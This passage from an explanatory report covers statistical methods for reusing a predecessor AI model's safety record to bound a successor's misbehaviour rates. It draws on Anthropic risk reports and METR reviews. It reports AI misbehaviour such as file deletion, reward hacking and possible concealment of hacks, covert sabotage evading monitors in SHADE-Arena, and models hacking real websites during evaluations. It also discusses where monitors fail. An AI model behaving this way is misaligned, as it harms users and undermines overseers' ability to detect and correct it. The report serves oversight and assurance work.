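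Suppose we use the two-point prior for the file-deleting agent, with c = 0.9, and the developer makes each stage as long as all the clean operation so far. The possibility that the successor is worse then adds at most 2.6 percentage points to the chance of a deletion during the stage. If each stage is ten times as long as the record so far, it adds at most about 7 points. These limits are the same whether the record contains 100 clean tasks or 100,000.

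The predecessor's own deletion rate adds to the risk. After 1,000 tasks without a deletion, the chance of one in the next 1,000 is at most 4.6%. After 10,000 tasks without a deletion, the chance of one in the next 10,000 is up to 20%, mostly because an agent no worse than its predecessor would still delete files about once in 50,000 tasks. Staging can therefore limit the risk from an unexpectedly bad successor, but it can't make the successor safer than its predecessor. It also requires a developer who is willing to stop when a deletion occurs.

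### What could justify c for a retrained model

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had estimated c, the confidence that the new version is no worse. For a bug fix they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers who try to remove faults succeed more often than they make things worse.

Salako and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for a higher c, such as the new system being the old one with known faults removed or an independent safety monitor added. A monitor gives the strongest argument, because the new system should fail only in a subset of the cases where the old one did. A developer who leaves a model unchanged but blocks deletions outside the user's working folder could reasonably claim a c close to 1, but slightly below it because the block might have unexpected effects.

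Retraining is more like another case on their list, where developers build a replacement using better methods. Those methods may produce better systems on average, but this particular replacement could be unusually poor, or the old system unusually good. Zhao and colleagues count a "thoroughly retrained" machine-learning component as a significant update, after which the old and new failure rates need separate treatment. They suggest basing prior confidence that the new version is no worse on how often similar claims about similar systems have proved true.

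The GPT-5 series gives a small sample for estimating such a frequency. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, only 7 of the 20 misbehaviour rates in Williams and colleagues' data stayed the same or fell, which suggests a c of 0.35 instead of 0.9. Some of the rises were tiny, one training change can move several rates at once, and none of the 20 categories is file deletion. Even so, a developer who claims 0.9 for a routine update would need a reason to expect a much better result.

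A paired test could supply that reason. If log changes are normally distributed around zero, c is 0.5 before the test. With the error estimated earlier for simulated ratios, c rises to about 0.83 if the successor's test rate is half the predecessor's and falls to 0.17 if it is double. To justify a c of 0.9, the successor's test rate would have to be at most about 0.4 times the predecessor's.

The table shows how much the choice matters for file deletion, assuming a clean test. Bounds are per 100,000 tasks.

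| c | No testing | 10,000 clean tasks | 50,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,002 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10,002 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 50,001 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.35 | 65,001 | 6.4 | 2.9 |

The assessor could instead claim that the successor is no more than three times as bad, which was true of 17 of the 20 rates. That raises the confidence to 0.85 and lowers the bound before testing to about 0.15. But after 50,000 clean tasks the bound is 6.1 per 100,000, higher than the 2.9 from the less certain claim that the successor is no worse.

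Any of these claims can fail if the conditions of use change along with the model. Littlewood and colleagues point out that their mathematics also covers an unchanged system in a new environment. Their example is the inertial platform from the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused on Ariane 5 because they wrongly believed conditions there would be no more demanding. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the "no worse" belief to a self-driving car that moves from autumn and winter to spring and summer in the same city. A new AI model often changes both the system and the environment, so the assessor needs confidence about both.

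### Has the guess only moved from a0 to c?

A critic could say that c is as much a guess as the discount weight a0, and that a developer who wants a low bound has the same reason to exaggerate either. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that choosing and justifying the stated beliefs needs more work. They also stress that the results are conservative only relative to those beliefs, so a bound based on an inflated c is not conservative.

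One reply is that c is confidence in a claim that can turn out to be true or false. After enough releases, a reviewer can check whether successors were no worse in 90% of the cases where an assessor said 0.9, whereas no one can check a discount weight this way. The method also doesn't rely on the detailed shape of a prior distribution, which nobody can defend.

Littlewood and colleagues also suggest using the method to check more optimistic models, by finding how much confidence in the new system would be needed to match those models' results. After 50,000 clean tasks, a power prior with a0 = 0.1 gives the file-deleting successor an expected rate of 1.7 per 100,000. If p is known to be 2 per 100,000, no value of c gives a result that low, so an assessor who reports 1.7 is also assuming that the successor may well be better than its predecessor.

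The reply is weaker for rare behaviours. In the last column of the table, c makes little difference because 50,000 clean tasks are strong evidence about a behaviour that occurs once in 50,000 tasks. If the predecessor's rate were 1 in 10 million, the same clean test would give a bound 9 times that rate with c = 0.9 and 57 times with c = 0.5. For the rarest and most severe harms, the bound depends almost entirely on c, a confidence that developers have so far had few chances to check.

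## Whether any weight can be justified when the size of the change is unknown

Every method described so far needs an input that an assessor cannot get from the two versions' own records, such as a spread estimated from other behaviours or a confidence that the successor is no worse, and the assessor may not have one. For any size of change between versions, some positive weight on the predecessor's record would improve the estimate. But any positive weight fixed in advance makes the estimate worse if the change is large enough, and the assessor may not be able to tell from the two records whether it is.

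### What two records show about the change

One predecessor and one successor give only one noisy change from which to estimate the between-version spread, τ. The file-deleting agent's two raw rates are equal, so the estimated log change is zero, but the exact 95% interval for the successor's count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6 expected events. If the predecessor's rate is 2 per 100,000, the successor's could be anywhere from a fortieth of that to 5.6 times as high.

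In the clean variant, where neither version has deleted any files, the records contain no information about the ratio of the two deletion rates. Suppose the predecessor's rate is λ and the successor's is k times as high. The probability that both records are clean is e^(−(1,000,000 + 50,000k)λ). For any k, even a million, this probability is close to 1 if λ is small enough, so two clean records fit a millionfold deterioration as well as they fit no change. The successor's own 50,000 clean tasks do limit its rate, to below 6 per 100,000 by the rule of three. More data on the predecessor would not lower that limit.

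Statisticians have many methods for this situation. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, found 218 methods for using data from one group of patients to draw conclusions about another. Of these, 164 adjust the weight according to how well the two sets of data agree. They note that the similarity of the groups is typically uncertain, and that the analyst has to justify or assess it within the chosen method.

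### The best weight when the size of the change is known

Suppose the assessor has two estimates of the successor's log rate. Estimate B comes from the successor's own record and is right on average, with a sampling variance of sB². Estimate A is the predecessor's log rate, which has a sampling variance of sA² and is off by the true log change, b. The assessor combines them as w·A + (1 − w)·B and wants the w with the smallest average squared error:

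- The two records are independent, so the variance of the combination is w²·sA² + (1 − w)²·sB².
- Only A is biased, so the squared bias of the combination is w²·b².
- Adding these gives a mean squared error of w²(sA² + b²) + (1 − w)²·sB².
- The slope of this expression is zero at w = sB²/(sB² + sA² + b²).

In the file-deletion case, with 1 new event and 20 old ones, sB² is about 1 and sA² about 0.05. The last column gives the squared error of the best combination as a share of the squared error from ignoring the predecessor.

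| True change, up or down | Best w | Equivalent a0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Factor of 2 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Factor of 3 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

The weight w is the share of the final estimate that comes from the predecessor, whereas the discount weight a0 is the fraction at which the assessor counts each of the predecessor's events. At a0 = 0.09, the predecessor's 20 events count as nearly two, against one from the successor, so they supply about two-thirds of the estimate. The a0 that corresponds to the best w is 1/(1 + x0·b²), where x0 is the number of old events. This is the partial-pooling formula with b² in place of τ². If the successor had ten events instead of one, the best w for a doubling would fall to 0.16, but a0 would stay at 0.09.

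The formula suits an assessor who knows how large the change is but not its direction. An assessor who also knew the direction would correct the old rate and then give it a weight of 0.95. The normal approximation behind the formula is rough when there is only one event, and it fails when the successor has no recorded events, because the log count then has no finite variance.

In the table, ignoring the predecessor is never the best choice, even after a tenfold change. But the table assumes that the assessor knows b when choosing w. If w is fixed first, using the predecessor reduces the error only while b² is less than sB²(2 − w)/w − sA². A weight of 0.95 helps until the rate has changed by a factor of 2.8, a weight of 0.65 until a factor of about 4, and a weight of 0.16 until a factor of about 30. Beyond those points, the error keeps growing with the size of the change.

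### Estimating the rate without knowing the change

Economists often have to choose between a precise estimate that may be biased and a noisy, unbiased one. *Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) examines how well an analyst can do without knowing the bias, b. It assumes that both estimates are normally distributed with known variances and puts no limit on b. It compares each method with an imaginary oracle who knows a limit on the size of the bias and uses the best method for that limit.

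Any fixed weight above zero on the biased estimate has unlimited worst-case error. A weight that depends on the data avoids this, because a very large bias makes the two estimates visibly disagree. Armstrong and colleagues look for the data-dependent method that minimises the worst-case percentage by which squared error exceeds the oracle's. In their main example, a precise method estimates that an extra newspaper raised voter turnout in US elections by 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. A more robust method gives 0.43, with a standard error of 0.14. Their adaptive estimate is 0.36, and its squared error is never more than 44% above the oracle's. If the analyst instead tests for a difference and then picks one of the two estimates, the squared error can be more than double the oracle's.

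A simpler method, soft thresholding, does nearly as well. If the disagreement is within a certain number of standard errors, the method treats it as noise and pools the data in full. If the disagreement is larger, the method moves the unbiased estimate towards the pooled one by that number of standard errors. For the file-deletion case, Armstrong and colleagues' approximation gives a threshold of about 1.2. The two versions' raw rates agree, so the method pools them and the estimate is 2 per 100,000. If the successor had deleted files three times, the threshold would be 0.94 and the estimate 3.6 per 100,000, between the pooled rate of 2.3 and the successor's raw rate of 6.

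With the variances of the main case, soft thresholding has a squared error 86% lower than ignoring the predecessor if the rate has not changed, and 2.3 times as high if it has changed enormously. The second figure grows as the old record gets longer relative to the new one, and is about 4 with 200 old events instead of 20. In an extreme example from Armstrong and colleagues, on how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings, the precise estimate has a standard error 80 times smaller than the unbiased one. The adaptive method returns the precise estimate, 0.071, instead of the unbiased 0.102, and its worst-case squared error is more than five times that of the unbiased estimate. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that a sceptic would accept this. If they cap the increase in worst-case error at 50%, the estimate rises to 0.080 or 0.085, depending on the method.

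These methods also involve assumptions about the change. Armstrong and colleagues show that their adaptive estimate is what a Bayesian would get from a particular prior on the bias, which is symmetric about zero and gives small biases the most probability. An assessor who suspects that a successor with wider permissions is worse does not hold that prior.

### Why an upper bound gains less

The adaptive methods produce a single best estimate, but a safety decision usually depends on an upper bound. No corresponding method exists for intervals. Armstrong and colleagues cite a proof that an interval that is valid whatever the bias must, on average, be almost as long as the interval from the unbiased estimate alone, even when the bias is zero. In the newspaper example, an interval of the usual width around the adaptive estimate contains the true value between 90% and 98% of the time, depending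 on a bias the analyst cannot know.

Clinical statisticians have an equivalent result for approval decisions, and it covers Poisson counts. Suppose a developer has to show that the successor deletes files fewer than 6 times per 100,000 tasks, and a regulator allows a 5% chance of approving a model whose rate is at that limit. Such a model would delete files three times on average in 50,000 tasks and would get through them cleanly 5% of the time, so the successor passes only if its test is clean. The argument by which Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, show that older data cannot improve on this goes as follows:

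- When the assessor tests the successor, the predecessor's record is already a fixed set of numbers.
- Any way of using that record, including one that adjusts the weight to the new results, therefore amounts to a rule about the successor's count, such as "approve if there are two deletions or fewer".
- For a Poisson count, there is already a rule that approves good models as often as possible at a given error rate. It uses the successor's count alone.
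- A method that uses the old record can approve good models more often only by exceeding that error rate.

The table applies this to power priors with different discount weights. The assessor approves the successor if its 95% upper bound is below 6 per 100,000.

| Discount weight a0 | Most deletions allowed | Chance of approval if true rate is 6 | Chance of approval if true rate is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
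| 0 to 0.03 | 0 | 5% | 37% |
| 0.04 to 0.08 | 1 | 20% | 74% |
| 0.09 to 0.12 | 2 | 42% | 92% |

Weights up to 0.03 keep the error at 5% only because they do not change the decision. Larger weights make approval much more likely both for a successor as good as its predecessor and for one three times worse.

The one exception to the proof is when the old data are still random and come from the same distribution as the new data. Borrowing can then improve the test at the same error rate. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues point out that this amounts to analysing both sets of data as a single trial. For AI versions, it would mean assuming that the model has not changed.

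### Whether more versions would help

Even data from a long series of older versions may not show which ones resemble the successor. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, prove a result of this kind for learning a rule that sorts cases into two classes, using many small datasets from related sources. Their setting is favourable in that the same rule is best for every source, but some sources are much more informative about the target than others. Unless the labels have little noise, no method can guarantee a better result than the target's own data allow, however many sources there are, because the uninformative datasets can look as good as the informative ones and outnumber them.

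The result changes if the analyst knows, at least roughly, the order of the sources from most to least relevant. A simple procedure can then reach any desired accuracy, given enough datasets. AI versions have a natural order, since a recent version is usually a better guide than an old one. This order is not always right. For example, GPT-5.4's rate of hateful content was much closer to GPT-5.1's than to GPT-5.2's.

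Hanneke and Kpotufe also note that with only one older source, there is always a method that adapts to how relevant that source is. This gives limited reassurance for a predecessor and successor, because the guarantee covers how quickly the error falls as the data grow and ignores constant factors, which matter a great deal when the successor has one event.

The other positive result, from Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, concerns independent observations whose distribution may change at every step. Using more past observations reduces sampling error but brings in data from more distant distributions. Their algorithm starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the number it uses until the estimates from the shorter and longer windows differ by more than sampling error would explain. They prove that its error is within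 a constant factor of the best guarantee an analyst could get by choosing a window with full knowledge of the drift, although the algorithm never estimates the drift.

For rare behaviours, this guarantee is too loose to be useful. It allows for a sampling error of around 1/√r with r observations. For 50,000 tasks that is about 450 per 100,000, more than 200 times the deletion rate. On the file-deletion record, the algorithm would pool almost all of the older tasks even if the successor's rate were 100 times its predecessor's. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates the sampling error from the data, which can give a tighter bound, but one deletion would still be too little evidence to detect a tripling of the rate.

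### Putting a prior on the change

Bayesian statisticians can reply that ignoring the predecessor is also an assumption about the change. In the formula for the best weight, w is zero only if b² is infinite, so an assessor who discards a million tasks is acting as if the typical change had no limit, which is implausible for a routine update. The assessor doesn't need to know b exactly, because averaging the squared error over a prior for the change replaces b² with the mean squared change. That single number is enough to set the weight. If changes average zero and have a spread of 0.7, as in the GPT-5 data, the best w is 0.65.

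The weakness is that rare, very large changes can dominate a mean square, and these are the changes for which there is least evidence. If the assessor keeps the same prior but allows a 5% chance that the rate has changed a hundredfold, the best w falls from 0.65 to 0.39. Such changes are hard to rule out, given that the rate of calculator hacking fell by a factor of at least 29 between two GPT-5 versions. With a half-Cauchy prior on τ, the mean square is infinite and the best fixed weight is zero, although a full Bayesian analysis with that prior would still borrow because its weight depends on the data.

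### Taking the worst case

Armstrong and colleagues show that if nothing limits the change, using the successor's record alone gives the smallest worst-case error. The developer then has no weight to argue over, and nobody has to defend a prior. An assessor who can defend a limit on the change may use it in place of b in the weight formula. A limit of a factor of 10 gives a w of 0.16.

If evidence from earlier versions gets no weight, an assessor who wants to show that a severe behaviour occurs less than once in 10 million tasks would need 30 million tasks without an occurrence from every new version, and most versions would be obsolete before testing finished. Assuming a limit on the size of the change saves testing only if the limit is right, because the error again grows without bound once the change exceeds it. Conservative Bayesian inference is a more moderate form of worst-case reasoning,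 but the assessor must state how confident they are that the new version is no worse.

### Choosing the weight from a tolerated error

A regulator can say in advance how often it is willing to approve a bad model, and anyone can check by simulation whether a given weight meets that standard. In the file-deletion case, a regulator who accepts a 20% chance of approving a model at the limit has in effect accepted a discount weight of up to 0.08. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for clinical trials, arguing that using relevant older data requires replacing strict control of false positives with a more appropriate measure.

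Trial statisticians have also tried to limit the error that older data can cause. *Testing for treatment effect twice using internal and external controls* proposes running one test on the trial's own patients and another that adds outside controls, with a correction for testing twice. It allots most of the permitted error to the first test, so the trial loses little power if the outside controls don't help. It also recommends reporting a "tipping point", the size of bias that would overturn the conclusion. If the assessor pools the file-deletion records in full, the successor meets the limit of 6 per 100,000 unless its rate is more than 2.25 times its predecessor's. A reviewer can more easily judge whether a change that large is plausible than whether a weight is right.

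A tolerated error, just like a target effective sample size, contains no information about how much the model has changed. Someone also has to justify accepting a 20% chance of approving a model at the limit, and the old record doesn't help with that.

### Admitting only identical systems

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, avoids the question of weights by letting engineers count past operation as "proven in use" evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those under assessment. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives a statistical justification for strict rules of this kind. Software failures follow a Poisson process if an unchanging environment triggers many rare, independent faults at random. When engineers change the software, the process that produced the old record is no longer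 the one they want to predict. Schäbe and Braband conclude that even a component that has only had bugs fixed usually has to be treated as a different component.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987, illustrates how little a clean history may prove. A rough estimate is that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours before the first incident. The standard requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for its lowest safety level, so this record would have fallen short. One of the faults appeared only if an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, a speed that took operators some practice to reach. An AI agent's users also change how they work with it as they gain experience, so even an unchanged model may not be operating under the same conditions.

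Salako and colleagues think it is reasonable to object that the IEC rule is "too Draconian". They agree that a small change can radically reduce reliability, but say this is rare, so the old record is only slightly less relevant after a change. They find discarding it most disturbing for systems that must be extremely reliable, because direct evidence for those is routinely insufficient. Their alternative is the "no worse" claim described earlier.

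Their argument is weaker for retrained AI models than for conventional software. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 3 of the 20 measured misbehaviour rates at least tripled, so large deteriorations were not rare. But if regulators applied the IEC rule to AI, it would also discourage improvement, because a developer who fixed a known fault would lose the whole record. The rule would admit almost no evidence from one version to the next, and assessors would still have to decide which changes are small enough for a model to count as identical. If they decided too generously, they would return to full pooling.

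### What each extra input would justify

None of these positions gives a weight that is safe for every possible change. An assessor can justify a positive weight by adding information, and how much the old record contributes depends on the kind of information. The table gives 95% upper bounds per 100,000 tasks. When the information is a limit on the change, the assessor counts the old record in full but divides its number of tasks by the largest increase allowed. This is valid as long as the true increase is no larger.

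| What the assessor knows about the change | Upper bound | Upper bound, clean variant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| The rate has at most doubled | 5.4 | 0.35 |
| The rate has at most tripled | 7.7 | 0.50 |
| The rate has risen at most tenfold | 19.8 | 1.3 |
| Past changes have a spread of 0.7 | 4.8 | 0.24 |

A limit on the size of the change helps most when the old record is clean, where even a tenfold limit cuts the bound by two-thirds. In the main case, a threefold limit barely lowers the bound, and with a tenfold limit the assessor would do better to ignore the predecessor. The two records cannot provide evidence for a limit, so that evidence would have to come from how the system works, such as a block that confines deletions to one folder.

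Figures based on past changes are lower than any of these limits, but they support a weaker claim. The 4.8 is a 95% bound only on average over changes like those in the GPT-5 series, and the 0.24 for the clean variant also leaves out new behaviours.

The most direct remedy is a paired test, which measures this particular change. If each version misbehaves 12 times on the same number of test tasks, the assessor can be about 95% confident that the successor's test rate has not doubled. But simulated ratios in the GPT-5 data had a typical error of 0.56, so a 2.5-fold increase in real use would remain plausible even after unlimited test tasks. The developer could support a tighter limit only by making the test more like real use.

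A stated loss, meaning how bad one possible mistake is relative to the other, can settle a decision that the evidence leaves open. Suppose the successor's rate is either still 2 per 100,000 or, with a probability of 6%, has tripled to 6. Allowing one deletion in the successor's test instead of none raises the chance of approval by 37 percentage points if the rate is unchanged and by 15 if it has tripled. That is worthwhile unless a wrong approval is more than about 39 times as bad as a wrong rejection. Allowing a second deletion adds 18 points if the rate is unchanged and 22 if it has tripled, and the cut-off falls to about 13 times. The calculation still needs the 6%, which came from past changes, so a stated loss does not remove the need to know how much models change.

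## Reporting a pooled estimate and reviewing one

Developers already treat earlier models as evidence about new ones in their published risk reports. The fullest public examples come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of these reports. Anthropic repeatedly argues from earlier versions, but where it does so, it gives no number for how much weight that evidence gets.

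### What Anthropic does with earlier versions

Anthropic (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 in a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Among later models, it applied the findings to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, in effect giving the Opus 4 evidence a weight of one for the first and zero for the other two. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic supplemented that evidence with a shorter version of its alignment audit. It excluded the other two because both were more aware of being tested and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable.

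Anthropic put numbers on some of the limits. The findings come into doubt if a new model has at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as the last covered one, or if it fails a sabotage test less than half as often as Opus 4 did. A small patch that uses under 5% of the original fine-tuning compute needs no new audit. These limits are easy to check, but they create the same jump as test-then-pool. The whole record applies to a model with 4.9 times the episodes, but none of it applies to a model with 5.1 times until Anthropic investigates further.

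By February 2026 the argument had its own heading, "Experience with prior models", in both Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all Anthropic models. Anthropic reasons that people had used its earlier models so widely that warning signs would probably have appeared if any of them had been pursuing harmful goals. None had appeared, and Opus 4.6 was similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities, so Anthropic considered it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 had such goals. Anthropic says the argument depends on having a predecessor with similar training that is not dramatically less capable, and on seeing no significant warning signs despite close observation. It also says that nobody can use the argument to declare all future models safe.

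Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gave the argument "less overall weight" because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. The update did not quantify this discount, so a reader cannot tell whether the weight fell from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.5 to 0.05.

The overall ratings have the same problem, since "very low" and "low" could be a factor of 2 apart or a factor of 100. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. In August it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

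According to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026), the formula in Anthropic's August report breaks the risk down into the probability that misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic fills in these terms with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". In 2025 it said that it did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability.

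Behaviour rates are easier to defend as numbers than the probability of catastrophe estimated from them. During the first week of internal use of Opus 4, staff generated about 15,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Another Claude model reviewed more than 95% of them, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious. If none contained a serious attempt to weaken security, as Anthropic's monitoring suggests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 21 per 100,000 sessions. If the monitor caught only half of such attempts, as it did on one set of simulated attacks, the bound doubles to 42.

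In September 2026 Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An assessor of the next version would also need the numbers of events and completions, because a percentage alone is not enough to construct a power prior.

### What METR made of this evidence

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the findings extended to Opus 4.1, partly on the basis of information that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. That information included estimates of how much more computation had gone into each new model, which METR could not directly verify. METR also found it unclear how much the argument from earlier models mattered compared with test results and informal early use, and asked Anthropic to say which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to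 be wrong. It recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers, to make claims of "not finding any concerning incidents" more convincing. A pooled estimate needs the same records, with an exposure for each.

METR was more sceptical in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6. After seeing private details of the training and running its own tests, it thought the changes since Opus 4.5 might be too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance. It also noted that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how often misbehaviour would have to occur to suggest dangerous goals. METR classed both as minor issues and agreed that the overall risk was very low. But it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That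 evidence came from the successor model itself and did not exist when Anthropic released it.

A third review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published on 8 May, assessed a different part of the February report, on the risk that AI automates research and development. It found that the evidence, which included a small staff survey, did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. The review covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models but not Mythos Preview, so reviewers' findings, too, either apply to a new version in full or not at all. For the August report, thezvi notes that the trust that can request an external review had not done so.

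### An order of work

A developer can make a pooled estimate much easier to check by settling most of it before the successor's results arrive:

1. Define the behaviour and fix the grader, including the test settings.
2. Match the successor's test tasks to the mix that users are expected to bring, or reweight both records to that mix.
3. List every earlier version with a record, and say which ones the estimate will use and why.
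4. State the discount weight, where it comes from, and how many events and tasks it adds.
5. Report the result at other weights, including 0 and 1.
6. Name the events that would void the estimate.

Settings belong in the first step because they can reverse a comparison. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the models could write their reasoning somewhere hidden, Opus 4 succeeded 26% of the time and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, 16%. When the monitor could read their extended reasoning, Opus 4 succeeded 0% of the time and Sonnet 3.7 11%. A report that named the test but not the setting could show either an improvement or a deterioration.

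In the file-deletion case, the published entry might give a mean of 2.4 and an upper bound of 4.8 per 100,000. It would give the source of the 0.09 weight, which is a between-version spread of 0.7 measured on another developer's models. It would also show that 1.8 of the 2.8 events counted come from the old record, and that the upper bound rises from 2.8 to 7.8 per 100,000 as the weight falls from 1 to 0.

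The events that void the estimate should include changes to the system as well as bad results. For the file-deleting agent, the changes might be a new grader, access to users' backups, or any retraining beyond a small patch. The assessor should also start again after ten or more deletions in the next 100,000 tasks, because that would happen less than 3% of the time if the true rate were at the upper bound of 4.8 per 100,000.

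### A tipping-point check

A developer who has to meet a limit should publish the smallest weight at which the estimate still meets it. For the clean variant and a limit of 1 per 100,000, that weight was 0.14. With the Gamma(0.5, 0) prior, the upper bound after n clean tasks is 1.92/n, so the steps behind it are:

- The bound reaches 1 per 100,000 at 192,000 clean tasks.
- The successor has run 50,000, so the old record must supply the other 142,000.
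- The old record has 1,000,000 tasks, so a0 must be at least 0.14.

The weight needed depends on what else is true of the records:

| Situation | Smallest a0 that meets the limit |
|---|---|
| No deletions, every deletion detectable | 0.14 |
| Successor's clean test extended to 100,000 tasks | 0.09 |
| Successor's clean test extended to 192,000 tasks | 0 |
| Monitoring catches only half of deletions | 0.33 |
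| One deletion in the successor's 50,000 tasks | 0.34 |

The developer should also state what the weight implies about the model. In the clean variant, a weight of 0.14 amounts to assuming that the successor's rate is at most seven times its predecessor's.

The translation leaves out behaviours that retraining introduces, and the old record may be irrelevant to those. If it is irrelevant, there is a 32% chance, given the successor's 50,000 clean tasks, that its rate is above 1 per 100,000. If the old record counts in full, the chance is negligible. The overall chance therefore reaches 5% when the assessor puts the probability that the old record is irrelevant at 16%. Reviewers can check that 16% against evidence. One of the three version changes in the GPT-5 series introduced a new misaligned behaviour, but the chance that a change introduces one particular behaviour, such as deleting files,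 should be much smaller.

The check also shows that a pass would be fragile. At a weight of 0.14, a single deletion in the successor's next 100,000 tasks would raise the bound to 1.3, above the limit.

### What a reviewer should look for

A developer with several earlier versions can make a new one look safer by borrowing evidence only from the version with the best record. If five versions' rates vary around a common level, with a typical difference of τ = 0.7 between any two, the lowest of the five will usually be a little over half the common level. A gap in the sequence is the sign of this selection, as when an estimate uses the version before last and leaves out the last, or uses different versions for different behaviours. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* has an appendix listing all the company's models by release date, and a reviewer could check the versions used against such a list.

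Graders often change along with the model. During the period Anthropic covered in 2025, the monitor that checked its coding agent usually ran on the same model as the agent, so a new version brought a new grader. Anthropic tested this setup and found that it caught simulated attacks about as well as a weaker monitor would. An unchanged grader's sensitivity can also vary with the material. A monitor based on Sonnet 3.7 caught 50% of one set of simulated attacks and 70% of another, enough to change a measured rate by a factor of 1.4. Its false-alarm rate was about 0.1%, or 100 per 100,000, which is 50 times the rate of file deletion in the working case, so nearly all the raw flags for such a rare behaviour would be false alarms. If a grader has become less sensitive, many unrelated behaviours will seem to improve at the same release. The reviewer can ask the developer to regrade a sample of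 old logs with the new grader.

A change in the task mix can also look like better behaviour. If the agent deletes files only when it cleans up folders, and such tasks make up 2% of the predecessor's work but 1% of the successor's test, the measured deletion rate halves although the agent has not changed. The rate within each kind of task stays the same, so the reviewer should ask for rates by kind of task. Anthropic expected people to give Opus 4 more access than Sonnet 3.7, but said most of the new uses would extend ones it had already tried. Usage logs could confirm that.

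If a developer trains the successor not to misbehave on the tests that both versions take, the test rate can fall while the rate in real use hardly moves, as happened with OpenAI's difficult prompts between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Tests written after training would show the gap. A model might also learn to hide the behaviour. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the reward hacks it caught (ways of scoring well without doing the task). It argued that the model had not just learned to conceal them, because mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning had fallen no faster than hacks in its code. METR replied that it is not obvious how the two rates should compare if a model is concealing its hacks. Anthropic had also told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not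 have been negligible.

Some failures go undetected in every model version. thezvi reports that Anthropic ran an evaluation 141,006 times in which models had unintended internet access, and that three of these runs involved hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed the incidents only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Before that review, an assessor would have counted no incidents and calculated an upper bound of 1.4 per 100,000 runs. Including the three incidents raises the bound to 5.0.

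Pooling makes this kind of error worse, because each version adds exposure to a count that is wrongly zero. Anthropic argued in April that its assessment would probably have caught Mythos Preview if the model had been coherently misaligned. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, discusses this property as the reliability of the assessment. If there is a one-in-five chance that an assessment can't detect a certain failure at all, ten clean versions don't lower that chance. Comparing versions won't reveal the problem either, so a reviewer needs to know how the monitoring performs on planted failures. METR recommended testing Anthropic's monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave and on incidents that people had found.

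The last fault is to add up exposure as if every task were independent. Survey statisticians correct for clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per cluster and ρ is the correlation between tasks in the same cluster. With 100 tasks per company and a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 5.95. The 1,050,000 clean tasks in the working case then count as about 176,000 independent tasks, and the upper bound under full pooling rises from 0.18 to 1.1 per 100,000, which is above the limit of 1 per 100,000. Reusing the same test tasks for each version has a similar effect, because three runs of the same 300,000 tasks cover no more situations than one. A reviewer should suspect this fault if a report gives total tasks but not the number of customers, projects or distinct tests.

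### Testing the weight on earlier releases

A developer can back-test its rule for weighting a predecessor's evidence by applying it to an earlier pair of versions, such as the predecessor and the version before it. The developer limits the newer version's record to what was available before its release, applies the rule, and compares the resulting bound with the rate observed in later use.

Suppose the version before the file-deleting agent's predecessor had deleted files 5 times in 1,000,000 tasks, or 0.5 per 100,000. The predecessor deleted files once in its first 50,000 tasks, and its rate over the full million was 2.0 per 100,000, four times the earlier version's rate.

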